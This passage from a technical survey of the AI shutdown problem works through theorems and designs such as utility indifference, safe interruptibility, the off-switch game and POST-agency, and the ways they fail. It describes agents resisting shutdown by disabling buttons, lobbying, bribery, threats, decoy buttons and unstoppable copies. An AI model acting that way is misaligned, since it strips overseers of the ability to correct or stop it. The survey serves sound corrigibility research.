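Suppose the fact-finding agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, if everything after that is the same. Suppose also that it doesn't mind whether it shuts down immediately or after one more step in which it discovers nothing. It then has these preferences:

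- It prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, because it is patient.
- It is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, because the extra step is worth nothing.
- By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

So the agent would give up all 50 facts at the first step to avoid a shutdown at the second. If it cared equally about facts no matter when it discovered them, it would give up 100 to avoid the shutdown.

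The general proof compares a trajectory that continues with one that is identical until someone presses the button. By Completeness, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. If it prefers to continue, then because it is patient, there is a trajectory it likes even better, in which it achieves less before the point of the press and more afterwards. By Transitivity, the agent prefers this trajectory to being shut down, so it would sacrifice some early achievement to avoid the press. If the agent prefers the shutdown, its patience means there is a trajectory it likes less than continuing, with an early gain and a larger later loss. The agent prefers the shutdown to that trajectory too, so it would give up the early gain to have the button pressed. An indifferent agent would make both sacrifices.

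A more patient agent demands less later for each unit it gives up now, so it will give up more to control the button. Thornley sees this as a trade-off, because patience also makes agents useful. The theorem establishes how much the agent would be willing to give up, but it doesn't estimate how much tampering would actually require. If people could keep the required sacrifice above the agent's limit, the agent would leave the button alone.

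### Which condition could a useful agent break?

Thornley's theorems cover more kinds of agent than the 2015 theorems, and they also specify when an agent acts on an incentive to tamper. He uses them to guide the search for a solution by asking, for each condition, whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether that would help keep the agent under control.

| Condition | Theorems | Thornley's assessment |
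|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | First, Second, Third | Armstrong's indifference breaks it and shows some promise, but has known failures |
| Transitivity | First, Second, Third | A useful agent might break it, but it is hard to see how this would help |
| Backward Induction | First | An agent that cannot think one step ahead is unlikely to be useful |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | As for Transitivity |
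| Better Chances | First | Minimally sensible action under uncertainty seems to require it |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | A natural candidate, but at most part of a solution |
| Completeness | Second, Third | Worth exploring |
| Patience | Third | Promising, but every degree of impatience costs some usefulness or leaves some risk |

No condition gets a clear yes to both questions. Thornley went on to develop the idea of breaking Completeness, which a later section covers.

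Armstrong's correction term breaks Option Set Independence because it makes the value of a shutdown depend on what else the agent could have done. Suppose the best available work is worth 10. The correction makes a shutdown worth 10 too, so the agent ranks it below another outcome worth 15. If work worth 20 becomes available, a shutdown is also worth 20, and the agent ranks it above that outcome. The agent's preference between the shutdown and the other outcome has reversed because the work worth 20 became available.

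The most obvious remedy is to make the agent dislike tampering, but that would violate the condition about button manipulation. It can also violate Pareto Indifference in the Third Theorem, unless the numbers for each step already include the dislike. Thornley considers training such an agent by putting it in an environment where it can block someone's access to the button and giving it a lower reward whenever it does. After enough rounds, the agent stops blocking people.

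Thornley's first concern is that the agent may have learned a list of forbidden methods instead of a general aversion to tampering. A capable agent could hide behaviour that people would object to, argue misleadingly against a shutdown, make threats, get other agents to block the button, build a decoy button, or create versions of itself that ignore the real one. The designers could train against each of these methods, but Thornley argues that nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell whether the agent has learned the general aversion or only the list. By the Third Theorem, a patient agent might also be willing to give up a lot to find a method its designers had not thought of.

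His second concern is that the aversion may be too weak. In the first section, the depot program left its button alone when its utility function subtracted 30 for a cut wire. Suppose the same program gets a machine that sorts ten times as fast. Leaving the wire alone is now worth 800 on average. Cutting it still takes 5 per cent of the day, so the program gets 950 − 30 = 920 and cuts the wire. An aversion that was strong enough in training can fail when the agent finds a much larger opportunity than it met there.

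### One reward for every environment

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, derived a negative result of a different kind. It concerns agents that receive a reward at every step and maximise the discounted total, in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each reward counts for 90 per cent as much as it would have one step earlier, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent observes only part of the world and relies on its beliefs about the rest. Nayebi's environments have three special features:

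- *OFF*, an action of the agent that shuts it down for good, after which it receives 0 at every step.
- *REWIRE*, an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant, which is more than twice as large as any reward the agent could otherwise get.
- Catastrophic states, which people consider bad but for which the agent receives a positive reward.

Nayebi's proposition is that no single reward function of this kind can satisfy all five desiderata from 2015 in every environment with these features.

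The proof has three steps. First, OFF is worth 0, so an agent that expects a positive total from carrying on will not choose OFF. Second, rewiring yields more reward than any other option. If ordinary rewards never exceed 1 and the constant is 3, the agent can get at most 10 by ordinary means but 30 by rewiring. Third, Nayebi adds a resource to the environment that the agent can reach only through a catastrophic state. The resource gives a reward of half the constant, which is still more than any ordinary reward, so the agent seeks the catastrophic state.

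The argument depends mostly on the second step. In the first, OFF is one of the agent's own actions, and the three features don't include anyone who asks for a shutdown or presses a button. The 2015 desiderata forbid an agent from preventing or causing a button press, so an agent that merely declines to switch itself off hasn't violated them. The third step conflicts with the second, because an agent that can rewire itself gets the full constant and has no reason to look for a resource that yields half as much. The third step therefore works only when the agent can't rewire itself.

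The order of the quantifiers also matters. The proposition rules out a single reward function that works in every environment. This doesn't imply the stronger claim that there is an environment in which no reward function works, just as a building with no master key can still have a key for every door.

The proof supports only the weaker claim, because it chooses the environment to suit the reward function. It sets the constant at more than twice whatever *R* gives and puts the extra resource where an agent maximising *R* will collect it. If the designers knew that rewiring always gave a reward of 3 per step, they could give 5 for each step of honest work. Over ten steps, the agent could then get 50 by working honestly and only 30 by rewiring. The designers could also penalise the catastrophic states they knew about. Both changes break the proposition's assumptions, so the proposition doesn't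 rule them out. The designers would still have to find a reward function that made the agent accept shutdown, which the 2015 paper found difficult even in a three-step model.

Nayebi's own proposal gives safety priority over the agent's task by adding up five scores with very different weights. In the workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, Nayebi argues that the gaps between the weights avoid the impossibility result. But a weighted sum is still a single number at each step, so the proposal seems to avoid the result because of what the sum rewards.

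### An agent that nobody has asked to stop

Thorstad accepts that the First Theorem follows from its conditions but denies that it describes the situation people worry about. He gives the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but when someone tells the dog to drop it, its preference changes and it obeys. In Thornley's shutdown-influencing state, nobody has asked the agent to shut down, so the theorem covers only what the agent prefers without such a request.

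Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. A request can change the agent's behaviour in two ways.

The first is through the agent's beliefs, because a request is evidence that something will go badly wrong if the agent carries on. Suppose the depot program's utility function gives −10,000 for a fire, and the program puts the chance of a fire at 0.1 per cent. A day's work then has an expected utility of 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 89.9, compared with 0 for a stopped day. If an urgent request from the operators raises the estimate to 5 per cent, the expected utility of working falls to 95 − 500 = −405, and the program prefers to be stopped.

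The First Theorem already allows for this, because its lotteries use the agent's beliefs at the time. If a request makes the agent prefer that the button be pressed, the theorem implies that it will choose Cause. That counts as a failure in Thornley's version of the shutdown problem but not in Thorstad's, which doesn't ban causing a shutdown.

The belief change helps only if the agent cares about whatever the person is worried about. Suppose the depot program's utility function counts only parcels, so a fire matters only because it stops the sorting. The request then lowers the expected value of the day's work from 99.9 to 95, which is still far better than the 0 from shutting down, so the program keeps resisting. The 2015 paper's agent, which wanted to drug people, would resist its programmers for a similar reason.

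The second change is in the histories the agent compares. After a request, the choice between Prevent and Cause is also a choice between defying someone and doing what they asked. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between the two, so it violates the condition about button manipulation even if it has no special aversion to touching buttons.

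Thornley defended that condition by arguing that designers could not be confident in such an aversion. Thorstad replies that designers need to train the aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and to resist requests to stop. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want, but Thorstad thinks this falls far short of showing that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning and cause an existential catastrophe.

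This reply shows that the First Theorem alone doesn't establish that a catastrophe would be hard to stop, but it does less to answer Thornley's practical concern. Respect for human preferences is at least as hard to define as button manipulation, and designers would also have to instil it through training that they can't fully check. An agent might learn to obey only the kinds of request it met in training, or its respect might be too weak to outweigh an unusually large opportunity. Designers may currently have neither the assurance of safety that Thornley wants nor the evidence of likely danger that Thorstad wants.

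Thorstad's model also leaves out tampering before anyone requests shutdown. An agent that expects its operators to become worried might disable the button first, or hide whatever would worry them. Before a request, the agent is in Thornley's original state, so the First Theorem applies. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem requires that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests when its actions would lead to a catastrophe, but his extended model begins when the person decides whether to make one. An agent that already respected human preferences might not tamper at this stage either, but that respect would have to come from its training, without a request to prompt it.

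In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to work out how likely a trained agent is to avoid shutdown. By Thorstad's account, they assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in its training situations. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or move to states it has never visited, at least one of which it can keep returning to. For any reward function that favours shutdown, there is another that swaps the reward for being shut down with the reward for the state the agent can return to. If the agent cares enough about the future, the second function favours staying on. Both functions are equally likely under the assumption, so the chance that the agent shuts down is at most about half, and it falls further as the number of such states grows. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal probability.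 It implies that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is as likely as not to steal an albino one if it has never seen one. He argues that current AI systems learn general features, such as what theft is, and usually apply them to new cases. He also notes that Krakovna and Kramar don't argue that situations like theirs are common or would involve a catastrophe. His criticism undermines their estimate of how likely resistance is, but it doesn't show that training will teach an agent to accept shutdown, which depends on what the agent learns about shutdown requests.

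## Can an expected-utility maximiser be made to accept shutdown?

An expected-utility maximiser has complete preferences, so Thornley's Second Theorem applies to it unless the value it assigns to shutdown depends on its other options. Researchers who wanted to keep expected utility have therefore changed other parts of the design, such as how the agent learns, how its designers compensate it for being shut down, and how much it knows about its own goal.

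### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

The agent in the 2015 paper starts with a full model of its world, but many real agents learn by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A turn outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers care more about the boxes outside.

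Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When the operator presses the button, a fixed routine, such as stopping all movement, takes over the choice of actions. An agent is safely interruptible if its own choices still approach the ones that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

Whether a learning algorithm has this property can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target, where *r* is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and *s′* is the next situation:

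- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

If an interruption forces the agent to do something useless in *s′*, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action there. Sarsa uses the value of the useless action, so a Sarsa agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove with a small example that interruptions can change what Sarsa learns. The discount factor γ is 0.5. The agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, for a discounted total of 1.8, or 1 at every step by going through a second location, for a total of 2. If operators interrupt at least half of its visits to the second location, and it earns nothing when interrupted, that route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay, and more training doesn't help. The remedy is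 to calculate Sarsa's update target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action forced by the interruption.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa are safely interruptible in environments with finitely many situations, each reachable from every other. The agent must also keep exploring, which it can't do if every interruption succeeds, so it has to ignore some button presses, with a probability that falls towards zero. The paper proves a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment but that no computer could run. In that proof, a button press after *t* steps works with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so after a million steps it would still fail about 7 per cent of the time.

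The forced routine satisfies desideratum 1 of the 2015 paper (shutting down when someone presses the button) without giving the agent any incentive to shut down. The theorems cover desiderata 2 and 3, because in the long run the agent learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They don't cover desideratum 4, which requires that the agent's successors can also be stopped. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, therefore classes the property as a subproblem of corrigibility. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have written a correct reward function, whereas the programmers in the 2015 paper want a button because they don't trust theirs.

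*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls the Q-learning approach "ignorance", because the agent behaves as if it will always act optimally in future. The review reports that Armstrong showed ignorance to be equivalent to indifference in a certain sense. This fits the 2015 result that an agent with the correction term acts as if nobody will press the button. Because the agent ignores future interruptions, it doesn't prepare for them. If operators stopped a robot every night at two o'clock, they would want it to put down what it was carrying first, and Orseau and Armstrong thought this might require a completely different solution.

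### Preparing for a shutdown without influencing it

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt point out that utility indifference gives an agent no incentive to maintain equipment that it needs only during a shutdown, to make sure that it receives the right instruction, or to avoid building subagents that nobody can stop.

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with the first and last of these. The agent maximises

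E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

Here "do" means that we fix the button's state in the calculation, regardless of what would otherwise have happened to it. Unlike the 2015 correction, this gives no information about how the coin landed in the earlier example. U_N is therefore worth 5 whether or not the agent builds the button-pressing arm, so the agent has no reason to build it.

The agent also now builds the construction machines that stop, as desideratum 4 requires. They are worth 9.99 + 0 = 9.99, while machines that keep running are worth 10 − 1,000 = −990.

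It has to give up the strict reading of desideratum 5, under which the agent acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button. The programmers also again have to choose the scale of U_S carefully. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent would sacrifice almost 1,000 units of normal work to keep the machines stoppable, even if a press were extremely unlikely, because the formula gives the two cases fixed weights.

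Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep people informed. Carey and Everitt therefore defined a stronger property, shutdown instructability, which depends on both the agent and the human. It has three parts:

- *Obedience.* The agent and its subagents shut down whenever the human asks.
- *Vigilance.* The agent makes sure that the human asks for a shutdown whenever the human's information implies that continuing would be worse.
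- *Caution.* Shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, the neutral level.

Without the third part, an agent could make itself indispensable, for example by taking over a power grid, so that even a vigilant human would not dare to switch it off.

An agent with all three properties never gives the human negative expected utility. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutting down, the vigilant human requests a shutdown and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The human therefore does at least as well on average as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

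An agent could also benefit people without obeying them. *Human Control* describes a chatbot that manipulates its user's instruction, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user asked. It shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot makes the user worse off than a shutdown would. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent is obedient and the human is vigilant if and only if the agent leaves the human at least as well off as a shutdown would, under every change of values that doesn't reduce the human's vigilance.

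The definition still allows some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall effect was good. Shutdown instructability is also hard to achieve. Carey and Everitt showed that causal indifference produces a shutdown-instructable agent if an obedient policy exists and indifference leads to vigilance and caution, but the second condition assumes much of what designers want to establish. Utility indifference needs more assumptions and produces only a weaker version, in which the agent obeys requests that actually occur.

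Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises an ordinary reward under three constraints: obedience, vigilance and caution. It works whenever some policy satisfies all three, because the definition it has to meet consists of those constraints. But vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who could write that down could build an agent that maximised it. They acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan and penalties for large or irreversible effects.

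### Holtman's correction

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) extended indifference to agents that act over many steps and can change their own reward functions. Holtman tested his designs in a simulated car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars worth 2 each or ten electric cars worth 1 each. After six steps, people press a button that lowers the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for a later press. Without a correction, it lobbies whenever lobbying has any effect.

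When someone presses the button, Holtman's agent receives a one-off correction of V_N − V_S. V_N is the future reward an agent could expect from that moment if it kept maximising its normal reward function, and V_S is the reward it could expect from maximising the shutdown function. With this correction, the factory agent stops lobbying.

The 2015 correction is calculated from the agent's expectations before the button is pressed, while Holtman's is calculated from the state of the world when it is pressed, including the effects of any bad luck. In his version of the coin example, the agent can stake a step's production of ten cars on a gamble that yields either twenty or none. If the agent loses, an arm presses the button. An agent with the 2015 correction takes the gamble even with a 30 per cent chance of winning, while Holtman's takes it only if the chance is at least 50 per cent.

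He proved that the agent meets desideratum 5 before the shutdown button is pressed and desideratum 1 afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent's best actions never lead to the loss of its reward function. It also relies on two technical conditions, which he removed in a later design.

Whether the agent meets desiderata 2 and 3 depends on engineering. The agent is exactly indifferent to the button, so a tiny side benefit is enough to make it tamper. In one simulation, it presses or disables the button if doing so raises production by 1 per cent. A tiny loss is likewise enough to stop it, whereas Thornley's patient agents would accept losses to control the button. Holtman suggests making tampering take substantial resources. For example, a remote centre could send the agent signed messages permitting it to continue, and the agent would treat their absence as a button press. The agent would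 have to break the encryption or attack the centre to disable this button.

The first of desideratum 4's two parts requires the agent to preserve its own shutdown behaviour, and the correction gives it a reason to do so. V_S is what an agent with an intact shutdown function could get. If the agent damages that function, it gets less than V_S after a press, and nothing makes up the difference. Holtman proved that the agent will not change its shutdown function if the change brings no other benefit.

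The second part is about subagents. Building machines that cannot be stopped lowers V_S, and the correction compensates the agent for that loss, as it did in 2015. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 to the normal reward whenever an agent maximising the shutdown function could no longer reach a minimum level of that function. With this penalty, the factory agent builds a second assembly line that it can stop.

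This penalty changes what the agent maximises before a press, and Holtman treats that change as an exception that desideratum 5 allows. The threshold also limits how much the agent will give up to keep things stoppable. But the penalty only works for harms that the shutdown function measures. In the factory, that function counts finished cars, so the agent has no reason to keep a line that produces only petrol engines stoppable. For such cases, Holtman assumes that advanced agents will prefer subagents they can redirect, because the agents' own plans may change.

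He also looked for ways in which the design could fail:

- *Bribery.* In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free cars if it gives up its correction. It accepts an offer of six. A penalty for changing the reward function raises the price to more than 5,000 cars, but a very large penalty would make the agent spend heavily on protection against giant meteorites and give in to implausible threats.
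- *Virtual self-sabotage.* The agent gains if V_S falls without any loss to its real prospects. It can achieve this by building a device that would wreck electric-car production if it ever detected an agent with only the shutdown function. No such agent will exist, so the device never goes off, but it lowers the calculated V_S and raises the correction. The agent then lobbies for an earlier press to collect the money sooner.
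- *Wasted investment.* The agent upgrades its petrol line just before a press that it can foresee, because it plans as if the press will not happen.

Holtman fixed the self-sabotage problem by changing how the agent calculates the correction, so that no device could distinguish the hypothetical agent from the real one. The wasted investment is one drawback of indifference. In later work, he reported that an agent that meets all the desiderata still does some lobbying for other reasons.

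### A bonus for accepting updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a procedure for turning a goal that resists updates into one that accepts them. The procedure gives the agent two versions of every action, one that rejects updates without penalty and one that accepts them. The reward for either version is the long-term value the action would have under the original goal if the agent rejected updates. The accepting version also earns a small bonus, δ. The agent maximises only its immediate reward, which already includes this long-term value.

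For the depot program from the first section, with a bonus of 1, the options look like this:

| Action | Rejects updates | Accepts updates |
|---|---|---|
| Start sorting | 100 | 101 |
| Cut the wire first | 95 | 96 |

The program starts sorting and accepts updates. It no longer has a reason to cut the wire, because it could reject an update without penalty. The bonus is the same whether or not an update arrives, so the program has no reason to cause one either. In this example, it therefore meets desiderata 2 and 3.

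The basic formula does not satisfy desideratum 4 on its own. It scores every action as if the agent rejected updates, so the unstoppable construction machines score 10 and the stoppable ones 9.99. It then adds the same bonus to both, which leaves the unstoppable machines ahead. Designers would need another rule to make the agent build machines that people can stop.

### Making shutdown the goal

The simplest way to stop an agent from resisting shutdown is to make shutdown its main goal, as Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, presents this as a failsafe in case an AI is more powerful than its designers expected. The designers could make shutdown hard to reach, so that an AI as capable as they expected would get on with its other work, while a much more capable one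 would get past the obstacles and switch itself off.

Such an agent meets desideratum 2, since it has no reason to prevent a press, but it gives up desideratum 3, a danger described by Theorem 2 of the 2015 paper. If the fixed reward for shutdown in the earlier example is 1,000, the default action is worth 5 + 500 = 505 and provoking the programmers is worth 0.9 + 900 = 900.9. An agent that couldn't reach its own switch might provoke people by doing something terrible. Conitzer adds that it might first release other powerful AI systems to make sure its shutdown succeeded, which would also violate desideratum 4.

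Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem, which has no ban on causing a shutdown, is more favourable to the proposal. But an agent that threatens people until they switch it off has created a new danger. The proposal seems safest when the agent can reach its switch harmlessly by the time it can do serious harm. Designers would have to judge both abilities in advance.

### The off-switch game

The designs so far start with a goal and adjust it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead studies an agent that tries to serve a human but is uncertain what the human wants.

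A robot is considering an action worth *u* to the human. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or defer to the human, who can let the action go ahead or switch the robot off. The human knows *u*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Acting is worth E[u] and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers and the human never makes mistakes, the human allows the action when *u* is positive and switches the robot off when *u* is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than E[u] or 0.

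Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot would lose 4 by disabling its switch, and it has no reason to switch itself off. In this example it meets desiderata 2 and 3 without any correction term, because the human's decision gives it useful information.

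Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

The robot stops deferring once the expected value of deferring falls below 2, which happens when *e*, the human's chance of error, exceeds 0.4. That is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, if the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is good with probability *p* greater than ½, the robot defers only while *e* is below 1 − *p*, that is, while it thinks people are less likely to be mistaken than it is.

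Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtained their results for particular models of the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary distributions of both and proved that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that an earlier game-theoretic version doesn't let the robot learn the human's preferences, and models the human's behaviour as a signal of those preferences.

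### When the agent stops deferring

The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it learns. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good, it defers only to a human who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Once it is certain, it gains nothing by deferring even to an infallible human, and it loses if the human makes any mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent that takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. An agent that starts out uncertain may eventually learn enough to have the same incentive.

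That would be harmless if the robot were certain only of true things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that the incentive to obey can disappear if programmers wrongly specify the set of reward functions the agent considers possible. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which a machine learns a human's goals while helping to achieve them.) In the example above, suppose the action is really worth −10, but a programming error leaves the robot with only two possibilities, +2 and +10. The robot is then certain that the action is good, so if the human reaches for the switch, it can only conclude that the human is making a mistake.

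The 2015 paper raised the same objection with its example of an agent that wanted to drug people, and the objection applies in the situation for which programmers want an off-switch. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For instance, obedience might require only that one small, verified module work correctly, not that programmers get an entire set of beliefs about human values right.

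A robot may also have better sources of information than its operator. Suppose the human errs 20 per cent of the time, so deferring is worth 6 − 2 = 4. If the robot can disable the switch and then learn what the human wants by reading their messages, which lowers its payoff by 1, it can expect 6 − 1 = 5. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out this possibility themselves. The robot still serves the human's interests as it understands them, but the human can no longer correct it if it misreads the messages.

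*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. A robot might have tested an action and found it safe, while the human sees only a warning light and would reasonably switch the robot off. Because the two share the same payoff, the robot does best by avoiding shutdown. The paper shows that, under optimal play, robots sometimes avoid shutdown even when they assist perfectly rational humans. Letting the two communicate never lowers their expected payoff, but limited communication can make the robot defer to the human less often.

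These results show that the original idea does not guarantee that the robot will let itself be switched off (hence the title of Sven Neth's 2025 paper, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*). The robot never has an incentive to obey as such. It defers when it expects the human's decision to improve the outcome, so it meets desideratum 1 only as long as its model of the human is good enough and the human is reliable enough.

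### The original problem and its revisions

Causal indifference, Holtman's correction and the corrigibility transformation address the problem largely as Soares and colleagues posed it. They take a goal that the programmers don't fully trust and try to make an agent that pursues it also accept correction. None comes with a proof of all five desiderata. Holtman gets closest. He proves desiderata 1 and 5, but needs physical safeguards for 2 and 3 and an assumption about advanced agents for part of 4. Causal indifference protects successors by weakening desideratum 5.

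The other designs solve revised versions of the problem. Orseau and Armstrong study what an agent learns from repeated interruptions, and Goldstein and Robinson allow the agent to seek its own shutdown. Carey and Everitt replace conditions on the agent's incentives with conditions on how the agent and the human behave. In the off-switch game, the agent's goal is whatever the human wants, so it has no separate U_N to defend.

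Some of these revisions may be improvements, since the 2015 paper didn't claim that its desiderata were final. But safe interruptibility assumes a correct reward function, and the off-switch game assumes that the agent assigns some probability to what humans actually value. If the programmers get either of these wrong, they will need an off-switch that works despite the mistake.

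## Do incomplete or ranked preferences avoid the theorems?

Thornley's Second Theorem, on agents with no preference about shutdown, applies only to agents with complete preferences. In 2025, he worked out a design for agents with incomplete preferences, called POST-agency after its main requirement, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. Nayebi started from his own negative result about single reward functions and split the reward into five ranked terms, with safety first.

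### A gap that no improvement closes

A preferential gap, unlike indifference, can remain when one of the options is improved. Thornley's example is someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give pistachio the same number as both kinds of mint while giving the two mints different numbers.

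Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. The length of a trajectory is the number of steps before shutdown. POST then has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

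The ice cream lover has no preference between mint and pistachio, but would clearly prefer pistachio if the mint had raisins in it. A POST-agent's lack of preference between short and long trajectories has no such limit. The fact-finding agent from the Second Theorem could lack a preference in at most six of its 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory. With POST, it lacks a preference in all 36, but it still prefers more facts to fewer in the 15 pairs of short trajectories and the 15 pairs of long ones.

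One objection is that such an agent can be exploited. It might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, which is worse than what it started with. It might then complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it can instead make a plan that avoids the bad sequence of trades and stick to that plan. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but designers only need it to be possible.

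### From POST to leaving the button alone

POST on its own could be dangerous, because an agent that chooses at random between lengths might also choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent always chooses between lotteries that each give every length some probability. If it gave a length zero probability and updated on evidence in the standard way, no evidence could change its mind, and it would accept absurd bets against that length. An early shutdown might be 1 per cent likely if the agent resists and 99 per cent likely if it allows shutdown, but both options include the same possible lengths. Thornley calls these same-length lotteries, and POST lets the agent have preferences between them.

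His argument adds three conditions:

1. *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries.* This extends POST from trajectories to lotteries. It follows from POST and three further conditions on preferences, or designers can train it directly.
2. *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts.* If the agent has no preference between some outcomes, it won't pay to make one of them more likely. Someone who doesn't mind which flavour a wheel selects won't bribe the ice cream seller to bias the wheel.
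3. *Maximality.* The agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and it picks at random among the rest.

The first two imply that the agent is neutral, meaning that it never pays to change the probabilities of different lengths. It prefers one same-length lottery to another if the first is at least as good for every possible length and better for at least one. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips and can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

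| Option | Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 2 | Paperclips if it comes at step 3 | Chance of the later shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An expected-utility maximiser resists shutdown because resisting has an expected utility of 1.8, compared with 1.2 for allowing it. A neutral agent allows shutdown because doing so is better at each length, with a utility of 1 rather than 0 at one length and 3 rather than 2 at the other. With Maximality, the same reasoning applies whenever, for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every length and better for one. Thornley thinks this condition almost always holds, because resisting uses up resources.

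Thornley's First Theorem left open what an agent does if it has no preference between a future with a button press and one without. The condition about costly shifts settles this when tampering has a cost, so much of the argument depends on it. Thornley expects ordinary training to instil it, because training would discourage a coffee-fetching agent from wasting the user's money on bribing the barista to hand it the left one of two identical cups. But a user who doesn't care which cup arrives may care a great deal whether the agent runs for a minute or a month, so ordinary training could reward an agent for paying a little to keep running.

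### What a useful neutral agent maximises

Neutrality does not settle many everyday choices. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. Which option is better depends on whether the agent is shut down before then.

Thornley therefore adds conditions under which the agent scores an option by a weighted sum of its values at each length. The weights are fixed, so the agent ignores how the option changes the probability of each length. With equal weights, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. This scoring requires the agent's preferences within each length to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Designers set the weights by training the agent to be indifferent between particular gambles. The agent then behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect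 when it will be shut down.

The agent's preferences between same-length lotteries are now complete. If Thornley is right that a competent agent only faces such lotteries, its missing preferences between lotteries of different lengths never show up directly in its behaviour after training. They still matter because they lead the agent to ignore the probabilities of the different lengths in its calculations.

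Jessica Taylor's causal indifference also adds up separate cases with fixed weights. Her formula sets the button's state by assumption, whereas Thornley's agent treats how long it runs as evidence about everything else. In one of his examples, if the paperclip agent resists shutdown and survives, it takes this as a sign that it is powerful, so it expects 10 paperclips instead of 2. With equal weights, resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4.

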